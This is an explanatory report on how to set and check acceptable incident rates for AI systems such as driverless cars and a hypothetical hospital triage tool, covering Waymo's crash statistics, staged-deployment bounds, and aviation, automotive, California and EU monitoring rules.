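Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate low death rates by test driving before release. Critics have questioned how they chose their numbers. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to an engineering mailing list, quotes Strigini's reply that the conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence. A strong prior can shorten the required distance, as in Zhao and colleagues' figure of 69 million miles. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, still calls it infeasible to demonstrate low rates of rare catastrophic events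 by mileage alone.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years. Waymo (2026) reports that the successors to those cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months, but 11 billion would still take over 50 years.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's safety data page compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

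| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% |

This is strong evidence about the most serious crashes. A monitoring plan that allows three incidents with a 5% consumer's risk has to run until a system at the unacceptable rate would average 7.75 incidents. If the human rate is taken as unacceptable, Waymo's cars have driven more than six times the distance this plan requires. With 95% confidence, their rate of serious crashes is at least 85% below the human benchmark, provided the benchmark is right and the cars and their surroundings stay the same.

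The record is much weaker for a single new city. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven about 5.4 million miles, with 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, both statistically significant differences. They had no crashes with a serious injury or death, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.2 over that distance, so a fleet with the human crash rate would have a 30% chance of having none. A zero-incident plan for serious crashes would need about 13 million miles in Atlanta alone.

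Waymo doesn't compare fatal crashes separately because its cars have not yet driven far enough. It counts them under serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Even if none were, that would not establish a death rate below RAND's benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over 220.6 million miles, with a 9% chance of none.

At 4 million miles a week, the cars would have reached 275 million miles in early July 2026. That would be enough only if nobody had died. With one death, the test requires 435 million miles; with two, 578 million; and with three, 711 million. The benchmark is also a poor match because it is a national average that includes motorways, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

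Other evidence suggests that deaths should be rarer too. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The large fall in serious injuries also suggests fewer deaths. This evidence supports a favourable prior, but only a count of deaths can show whether the cars have a rare kind of failure that kills people but seldom causes lesser injuries.

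### How far to trust the benchmark

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and it publishes their identifiers so that others can check them, but the mileage comes only from the company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study that used the same method on 56.7 million miles, again with mileage from the company. It found significant reductions in all three outcomes. Waymo's announcement of the newer results includes a quotation, chosen by the company, in which Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan praises the care taken over the comparison.

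Several features of the comparison favour one side or the other:

- The police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%. The benchmark for serious crashes has no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are.
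- Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Crash rates are usually higher late at night.
- The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. A joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re therefore also compared Waymo's cars with recent models. Over 25 million miles, they had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models and 92% fewer than human-driven vehicles in general.
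- Waymo sets aside a possible serious crash until it obtains the police report. With only three in the count, three more would lower the reduction from 94% to 88%.

Jang found that operators' written accounts sometimes omit a recorded injury, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on them. Waymo's comparison mostly avoids this problem because it uses the written account only when the severity field is marked unknown.

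Human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, so a badly chosen benchmark could make a large difference. But the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high, even after allowing for chance, to cancel the reduction in serious crashes, and none of these problems seems large enough to cause that.

Mixing software versions matters more for a decision about the future. Waymo pools all its driverless miles because splitting them by version would leave too few to compare. The total shows that the service as a whole has had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but not that the latest version is as good as earlier ones. Waymo relies on a separate safety review before releasing each new version.

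### Harm during the monitoring period

All of this evidence comes from exposing people to the cars. If a zero-incident period with β = 5% runs to its end, a system at the unacceptable rate causes three incidents on average, however rare the incidents are. That average is three harmed patients in 30 days for the triage tool, and three deaths in 275 million miles for a car with the human death rate.

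Stopping at the first incident reduces the average number of incidents to 0.95, because an unacceptable tool has a 95% chance of causing one before the period ends. The hospital would withdraw the tool after 9.5 days on average. Under the 105-day plan, stopping at the sixth incident reduces the average number from 10.5 to 5.9.

Some of these incidents would have happened anyway. In the earlier invented comparison, nurses without the tool have one incident per 20,000 cases, so an unacceptable tool adds 1.5 incidents in 30 days, not three. A self-driving car as dangerous as a human driver adds no deaths if its miles replace miles driven by humans. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives another reason for early use, which is that cars that learn on the road might become safer than human drivers sooner and save more lives overall. But crashes by an immature technology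 could also provoke a backlash that ends the industry.

A favourable total doesn't settle who should bear the risk. Driverless taxis endanger cyclists who never chose to take part, as well as the passengers who did. A patient may arrive at an emergency department unconscious, and few patients could go to a different one. Most of the people at risk can't give individual consent, so somebody has to decide for them. The developer and the hospital shouldn't decide alone, since both may gain from the tool. A regulator or an ethics committee that includes patients could approve the monitoring plan in advance. The hospital could publish the number of incidents it will tolerate, and let patients who can choose ask for a nurse's ranking instead of the tool's.

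Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability. Giving a share to people who never chose the product is hard to justify. Kalra and Paddock also want regulations to include scheduled safety reviews, so that the requirements can change as evidence comes in.

Strigini (2023) suggests in workshop slides that people may accept "safe" as meaning a low probability of accidents, but are uneasy when that probability is itself uncertain. A monitoring period exists because of that uncertainty, so the people who approve the period should be told how large the uncertainty is, even if this makes them uncomfortable.

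The hospital can always stop early, since withdrawing a tool raises only the producer's risk. Under the 105-day plan, the hospital might pause a tool if three incidents occur in the first 16 days. This rule would pause 22% of tools at the unacceptable rate and fewer than 1% of those at the good rate. The cause of an incident can also matter more than the number of incidents. If one death shows that the tool ranks every patient with a certain symptom as non-urgent, the hospital should not wait until it reaches the limit in its plan.

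### Expanding use in stages

Harm also depends on how many people use a system before anyone notices a fault. Suppose the triage tool has a fault that kills one patient in 10,000, and staff take 14 days to connect a death with the tool. One hospital would have an average of 1.4 such deaths in that time. If 180 hospitals had started using the tool on the same day, together they would have 252.

*Staged deployment* limits this by expanding use in steps, with each step justified by the record of the earlier ones. Bishop and colleagues calculate how large the next step can be. Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, and its central bound comes from a 2013 paper by Strigini and Povyakalo.

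The assessor has to supply only P, the prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause the severe incident. The remaining probability, 1 − P, can belong to any failure rates. Suppose the system has completed some exposure without an incident, and the next stage is k times as long as all the exposure so far. Let x be the probability that a system with a given fault would have come through the past exposure without an incident. The probability that the next stage is also free of incidents is then at least the lowest value of

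[P + (1 − P) · x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P) · x]

for any x between 0 and 1. A very bad fault would already have shown itself, and a very mild one would probably stay hidden during the next stage too. The worst case lies between them. For P = 92% and k = 5, it is a fault that had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far but has only an 11% chance of staying hidden to the end of the next stage. Even then, the next stage has a 95% chance of passing without an incident.

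Bishop and colleagues tabulate the prior probability that each size of stage requires. These are some of their results:

| Next stage, compared with all past exposure | Prior needed for a 90% chance of no incident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times as long | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
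| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The past record adds a good deal to the assessor's confidence when the next stage is modest in length. An assessor who is 82% sure the system has no fault can be 95% sure that a stage as long as the record so far will pass without a severe incident. For a stage 100 times as long, the record adds almost nothing, which is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's argument.

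### A worked schedule

Suppose, only to show the arithmetic, that the regulator is 92% sure that the triage tool has no fault that could kill a patient. It wants a 95% chance that each expansion will pass without such a death. Each stage lasts 30 days and can be five times as large as the whole record before it:

| Stage | Cases completed before it | Hospitals | Cases in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
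| 1 | 0 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 5 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 180,000 | 30 | 900,000 |
| 4 | 1,080,000 | 180 | 5,400,000 |

The tool reaches 180 hospitals after 90 days of use, plus 14 days after each stage for late reports. The first stage has no earlier record to rely on, so its guaranteed chance of passing without a death is only 92%, and the regulator has to accept that or find more evidence first. The chance of any death over the whole schedule is at most 8%, even though each later stage has a 5% risk, because the regulator is 92% sure that the tool has no fatal fault.

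The method also limits deaths. In the worst case, each stage after the first averages about 0.16 deaths, even if nobody stops the stage when the first patient dies. A regulator who is only 50% sure can make each stage a fifth as large as the record so far. Reaching the same total would then take 30 expansions instead of three.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted exposure faster. Bishop and colleagues call this permitted exposure the *confidence horizon*. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. A horizon of five times the past distance then lasts about 1.45 times (√6 − 1) as long as the fleet has already operated. In one of their examples, five vehicles operate for two years without an incident, which would support another ten years at the same fleet size. If production then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon lasts ten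 months. Adding three a month during the first year of production instead makes it last more than 15 months.

### Where the staged method stops working

The method depends on P, and for machine learning a zero failure rate is rarely believable. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible for a vehicle with a simple, well-verified safety monitor in a closed site such as a mine, but not for a car in city traffic. Experts have also been wrongly confident before. Bishop and colleagues cite early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), uses the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima to show how wrong an assessment before operation can be.

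For city cars they replace perfection with a rate so low that it hardly matters over the next stage. In their example, a developer is 80% sure that its cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each stage. The next stage can then be three times the past exposure. One car drives for a month, three drive in the second month and nine in the third, which makes 13 vehicle-months. If none has an accident, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. (The paper gives the accepted probability of an accident as 90% at one point, evidently a slip for 10%.)

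The approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months, if each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. After that, even cars that meet the assumed limit have a noticeable chance of an accident, and driving alone can't show that they are better than the limit. The developer needs further evidence, such as more extensive simulation, to justify a lower limit or greater confidence in it.

One severe incident ends the schedule, because all the confidence depended on the system being fault-free, and the incident rules that out. Bishop and colleagues consider this rule reasonable early on, when even one accident would be a strong warning. The rule becomes too strict once a fleet has driven so far that even an acceptable system would be expected to have had a few incidents. A plan that allows a fixed number of incidents is then more suitable, as in the case of Waymo, which had three serious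 crashes when 50 were expected.

Staging also tends to break the assumption that conditions stay the same, since each expansion brings in new places. The first triage hospital can't represent 180 others. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives a driving example in which the assessor is 90% sure that the new conditions are no harder than the old. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new conditions, adding 1,000 from the old ones raises the guaranteed confidence only from about 84% to 90%, and further old data add little. A developer planning a fast expansion may therefore gain more from testing the tool early in a few very different hospitals than from a longer record at the first one.

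## Monitoring periods in regulation and industry

Few rules contain a complete monitoring plan, which would specify how much operation to observe, how many incidents to allow and what to conclude from the result. Rules in older industries come closest. Aviation regulators compare engine shutdowns with a published rate, and carmakers can rely on parts that have run long enough without an incident. Most rules for AI systems require the developer to keep collecting data but don't specify what record would be good enough.

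### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

If one engine of a twin-engine aircraft stops, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other engine. Extended operations (ETOPS) approval lets such an aircraft fly routes up to a set time, such as 120 or 180 minutes, from the nearest suitable airport. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each combination of aircraft and engine under *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its airworthiness standards.

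Under the service experience method in the FAA's final rule on extended operations (2007), an airplane-engine combination must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. The FAA also compares the combination's average rate of in-flight shutdowns over 12 months with a limit. The 250,000-hour figure predates the rule, and a Federal Register (2003) notice describes it as the normal basis for 120-minute approval under earlier guidance.

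The rule doesn't state a consumer's risk, but the Poisson formula for fixed plans gives one. The last three columns below are calculated assuming that all 250,000 hours fall within the 12 months.

| Approval sought | Limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns allowed | Engine exactly at the limit passes | Rate that passes only 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 | 52% | 0.078 |
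| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 62% | 0.042 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2 | 54% | 0.025 |

An engine whose true shutdown rate is exactly at the limit passes more than half the time because the FAA compares the limit with the observed rate, not with an upper confidence bound. Even with a million hours and 20 shutdowns allowed, an engine at the 180-minute limit would pass 56% of the time. More hours do make clearly worse engines less likely to pass. An engine with twice the permitted rate passes 7% of the time after 250,000 hours and well under 1% of the time after a million.

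The FAA could cut the consumer's risk at the 180-minute limit to 5% by allowing only one shutdown in 250,000 hours. An engine with half the permitted rate would then fail to qualify 71% of the time, compared with 4% now. Alternatively, the FAA could keep allowing five shutdowns and require about 526,000 hours.

The high consumer's risk is less alarming because one shutdown doesn't bring down the aircraft. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, a twin-engine aircraft loses one engine about once in 25,000 flight hours. The other engine then has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of stopping during a three-hour diversion. If the two events are independent, and every first shutdown happens three hours from an airport, the aircraft loses both engines 2.4 times in a billion flight hours. No fleet could fly enough hours before approval to confirm that rate by counting double failures, but 250,000 hours are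 enough for a rough estimate of the single-shutdown rate.

The calculation fails if both engines stop for the same reason, such as contaminated fuel or a mistake that a mechanic repeats on both. The FAA therefore also requires the applicant to list every shutdown and show that it has an effective correction for each cause. The rule doesn't require a correction if the fleet's shutdown rate is already low enough, if the manufacturer can't find the cause, or if no correction is technically feasible.

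An applicant for 180-minute approval that exceeds the limit can still proceed by adding maintenance or design requirements that it has shown would bring the rate down to 0.02. The FAA thus gives credit for a repair before the repaired engines have built up a record, which Littlewood and Wright's stopping rule for reactor software doesn't allow. This credit may be easier to justify for a cracked part than for a retrained model, since engineers can usually test the replacement part on its own.

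The FAA can also accept fewer hours if the applicant has compensating factors, including experience with another aircraft. A combined method requires only 15,000 engine-hours, plus extra design reviews and tests. An engine with a shutdown rate at the 180-minute limit would have a 74% chance of completing those hours without a shutdown, so nearly all of the assurance comes from the engineering evidence. In Bayesian terms, the FAA is relying on a strong prior, although it doesn't calculate one.

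Aviation continues monitoring after approval and applies a numerical standard both before and after it. According to ARSA (2024), an association of aircraft repair stations, the rates for approved aircraft are 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. CustomsMobile, a site that reprints US regulations, gives 0.02 as the rate to be maintained for 120-minute approval once all operators have made the required corrections.

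### Parts that are proven in use

A carmaker can argue that an existing component is *proven in use* and so skip some of the development work that a new component needs. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets the service record required for each level of risk. For the most demanding level, the carmaker must show with 70% confidence that incidents that could breach a safety goal occur less than once per billion hours. This takes 1.2 billion hours of service if no such incidents occur.

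The 1.2 comes from the zero-incident formula, since ln(1/0.3) is 1.204. So a component exactly at the limit would pass 30% of the time, six times the consumer's risk in the triage plans. At the same confidence, the triage tool would need only 12 days without an incident. One incident would double the component's required record to about 2.4 billion hours.

A mass-produced car model can accumulate a billion hours of use within a few years, since a million cars that each run 400 hours a year reach 1.2 billion hours in three. But customers may not report every failure, and a component in a new model may face different conditions. The carmaker has to show that its records are complete enough and that neither the component nor its use has changed in a way that affects safety. A developer that updates a machine-learning system every month would struggle to show that nothing relevant to safety had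 changed, however many miles the cars had driven.

### California's permits for driverless vehicles

California has the most developed mileage requirements for AI systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, which created the state's first route to approval for heavy trucks, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without a driver, and then applies for full deployment (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

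In California, most manufacturers of autonomous vehicles must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before testing without one. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* then requires another 50,000 miles without a driver before the cars can carry the public commercially. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, up to 400,000 of which can come from other states. In each case, the miles must cover the conditions in which the vehicles are meant to operate.

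The rules set these distances without limiting how many incidents can occur over them. The manufacturer reports its crashes, hard-braking events and breakdowns, and must satisfy the DMV that its system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington points out that the rules don't define this term. The rules also require a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, which the DMV can have outside experts review.

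Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash doesn't by itself show that a car is safer than human drivers. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about 3.9 injury crashes per million miles, and a car with that crash rate has an 82% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. To show with 95% confidence that its car's rate is lower, a manufacturer would need about 766,000 miles with no injury crashes. Miles driven with a safety driver are weaker evidence, because the driver may prevent crashes that the test should reveal.

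The mileage requirement is better understood as a minimum amount of experience. It can expose frequent faults, such as a car that stops in traffic every few hundred miles, and it prevents a manufacturer from applying with almost no local driving. The DMV depends on the safety case for rarer failures.

A manufacturer must apply again before it makes certain changes, such as adding a new area or road type, or raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Each new application requires another 25,000 test miles for cars, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. A software update doesn't require a new application unless it brings one of these changes, so a manufacturer can retrain its driving model without starting a new mileage count.

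After deployment, manufacturers report their miles, breakdowns and system failures every quarter. They must also report when nothing happened, so the DMV can tell an uneventful quarter from a missing report. The DMV also receives each vehicle's mileage, so it can calculate rates that outsiders often can't.

According to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a testing permit lasts two years, but a deployment permit stays valid until the manufacturer surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it. The DMV can also restrict the fleet's size, area, hours or the types of road it uses.

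In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It did so because Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, which it called an imminent hazard. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective action, while its taxis continue on ordinary streets. Waymo had suspended its freeway service earlier in the year.

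The DMV based the ban on a recurring type of failure on one type of road, not on a published incident rate. Waymo's low overall rate of serious crashes is weak evidence of how safely its cars drive through freeway construction zones, which may account for only a small share of its miles. Land Line reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November, but without each company's mileage, those counts can't show whether Waymo's cars crash more often than others.

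The rules may still change. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that the Teamsters union sued the DMV over the regulations as the first approvals to test heavy trucks went to companies including Aurora and Kodiak. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes another state law with wider reporting duties, most of which start on 1 July 2028. It also reports that the federal government plans to consult on performance standards for automated driving, which could eventually supply the missing limit.

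### Monitoring without an acceptance point

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes, report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle, and correct the problems it finds. This process must be ongoing, and the regulation sets no mileage after which the authority accepts the incident rate.

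Manufacturers of medical devices, which can include AI tools such as the triage system, have similar duties. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. For some devices, the FDA can also order surveillance for up to 36 months. The surveillance must address a specific question and last a fixed time, but the law doesn't set a threshold that the device must meet.

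The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 comes closer to a statistical rule. Manufacturers must report serious incidents individually, along with any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. They specify the statistical method and observation period in advance in their monitoring plan. They use this method to detect a worsening record, not to show that the device passes a test.

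Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must monitor each system throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. National authorities can order them to correct or withdraw a system. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage of patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so in practice it takes effect on the same dates.

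The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A single event triggers these duties, so the laws don't need to define an acceptable failure rate.

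A monitoring plan needs a definition of an incident, and Sidhu and colleagues show that the field is far from agreeing on one. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers actual harm. SB 53 includes some deception by a model even if it harms nobody. Suppose again that the triage tool has 20 near misses for every harmful incident. In 30 days at the unacceptable rate, a hospital using the database's definition would count about 63 incidents, while one counting only harm would find three.

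Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The 105-day plan allows five incidents, so if one software fault harms six patients, the answer determines whether the hospital accepts or rejects the tool.

Automated monitoring would miss some incidents under any definition. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. A hospital that relied on automated monitoring with the same gap would have to extend its 30-day zero-incident period to 49 days. Sidhu and colleagues propose common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template. These would make records from different hospitals or developers easier to compare, but a regulator would still have to choose the acceptable rate.

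### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it counts | Exposure | Limit on the rate | Who decides | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETOPS, up to 180 minutes | In-flight engine shutdowns | 250,000 engine-hours; rate averaged over 12 months | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours | FAA | Corrective actions |
| ISO 26262, highest level | Incidents that could breach a safety goal | 1.2 billion hours with no incidents | One per billion hours | Carmaker, with independent review | Longer record or new development work |
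| California deployment permit | Miles, crashes, breakdowns and system failures | 100,000 miles for cars, 1 million for heavy trucks | None | California DMV | Refusal, restriction, suspension or revocation |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Safety-relevant incidents | No fixed amount | None | Approval authority | Report and correction |
| US medical device rules | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | No fixed amount; up to 36 months under some orders | None | FDA | Investigation, correction or recall |
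| EU Medical Device Regulation | Serious incidents and rising trends in others | Observation period chosen by the manufacturer | None common to all devices | Manufacturer and national authorities | Correction or withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Performance data | System's lifetime | None | Provider and national authorities | Correction or withdrawal |

Only the first two rules set both an exposure and a rate. California sets only an exposure, and the other four require monitoring but set no acceptance point.

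### A fixed verdict or permanent monitoring

A defined acceptance point makes the process predictable. The developer of the triage tool can calculate its chance of passing before it pays for a trial, and the hospital knows when it will have an answer. In California, a manufacturer can complete every required mile and still not know whether the DMV will consider the remaining risk reasonable. A published limit would also make it harder for a regulator to treat companies with the same record differently.

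The type of monitoring also determines who has the burden of proof. Under a monitoring plan, the tool fails unless the developer shows that its incident rate is low enough, so missing data count against the developer. With open-ended monitoring, the tool stays in use until somebody shows that it is harmful. California shifts the burden at deployment. The manufacturer must first satisfy the DMV, which then needs grounds to restrict the permit.

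Permanent monitoring is necessary because the tool, its patients and its users can all change after a regulator accepts its failure rate. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver before the DMV banned it from freeways over a specific kind of failure. A regulator who had accepted the company's overall crash rate and then stopped monitoring would have missed that failure.

The two approaches conflict only if monitoring stops once the system is accepted. The stronger, practical objection to a fixed limit is that no period short enough to be useful can demonstrate an acceptable rate of very rare harms. A regulator who insists on a number may then choose one that the test can check instead of one that protects people. This objection is weak for incidents as frequent as those of the triage tool.

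### A proposal for provisional approval

A regulator could combine a fixed verdict with permanent monitoring by granting provisional approval first. The scheme below is a proposal for the hypothetical triage tool, although ETOPS already has some of its features.

1. Before the first patient arrives, the regulator publishes the definition of an incident, the two rates and the plan. The hospital will monitor for 105 days and accept the tool if it has at most five incidents.
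2. During this period, staff search patient records for missed incidents. The provisional approval expires on day 119, which allows 14 days for late reports, unless the regulator has confirmed that the tool passed.
3. After a pass, staff stop the full search but continue to record incidents and audit a sample of cases. The hospital reviews the count every 90 days.
4. Seven or more incidents in a 90-day period reopen the decision. So does a substantial update, a new group of patients or a pattern of serious failures with the same cause.
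5. While the decision is open, nurses check every ranking. The regulator then restores the approval, orders a new trial or withdraws the tool.

The expiry date keeps the burden of proof on the developer. If the hospital loses its records or the tool handles too few cases, the approval ends. The regulator also has to limit the number of new trials.

At the good rate, a tool averages 2.25 incidents in 90 days and has a 0.8% chance of reaching seven, which gives about a 3% chance of an unnecessary review in a year. An unacceptable tool averages nine incidents and has a 79% chance of reaching seven, so the hospital has a 96% chance of reopening the decision within two periods. If such a tool passes the first trial, it harms about 11 more patients on average before a review starts. Without the later monitoring, it would harm 36 or 37 a year for as long as the hospital used it.

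These figures assume that the lighter monitoring still finds every incident. If it finds only half, an unacceptable tool reaches the trigger of seven recorded incidents 17% of the time. Lowering the trigger to four raises that to 66%, but a good tool would then face an unnecessary review in about one year in ten. The regulator should estimate how many incidents the lighter monitoring misses before allowing the hospital to reduce the searches.

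A count that reaches the trigger should start a review, not an automatic ban. If 20 hospitals used a good tool with the seven-incident trigger, the chance of at least one false alarm among them each year would be about even. A tool with one incident per 20,000 cases, a rate the original plan neither clearly accepts nor clearly rejects, would reach the trigger in about half of all years. A review can use information the count leaves out, such as whether the incidents share a cause and whether other hospitals have seen the same problem.
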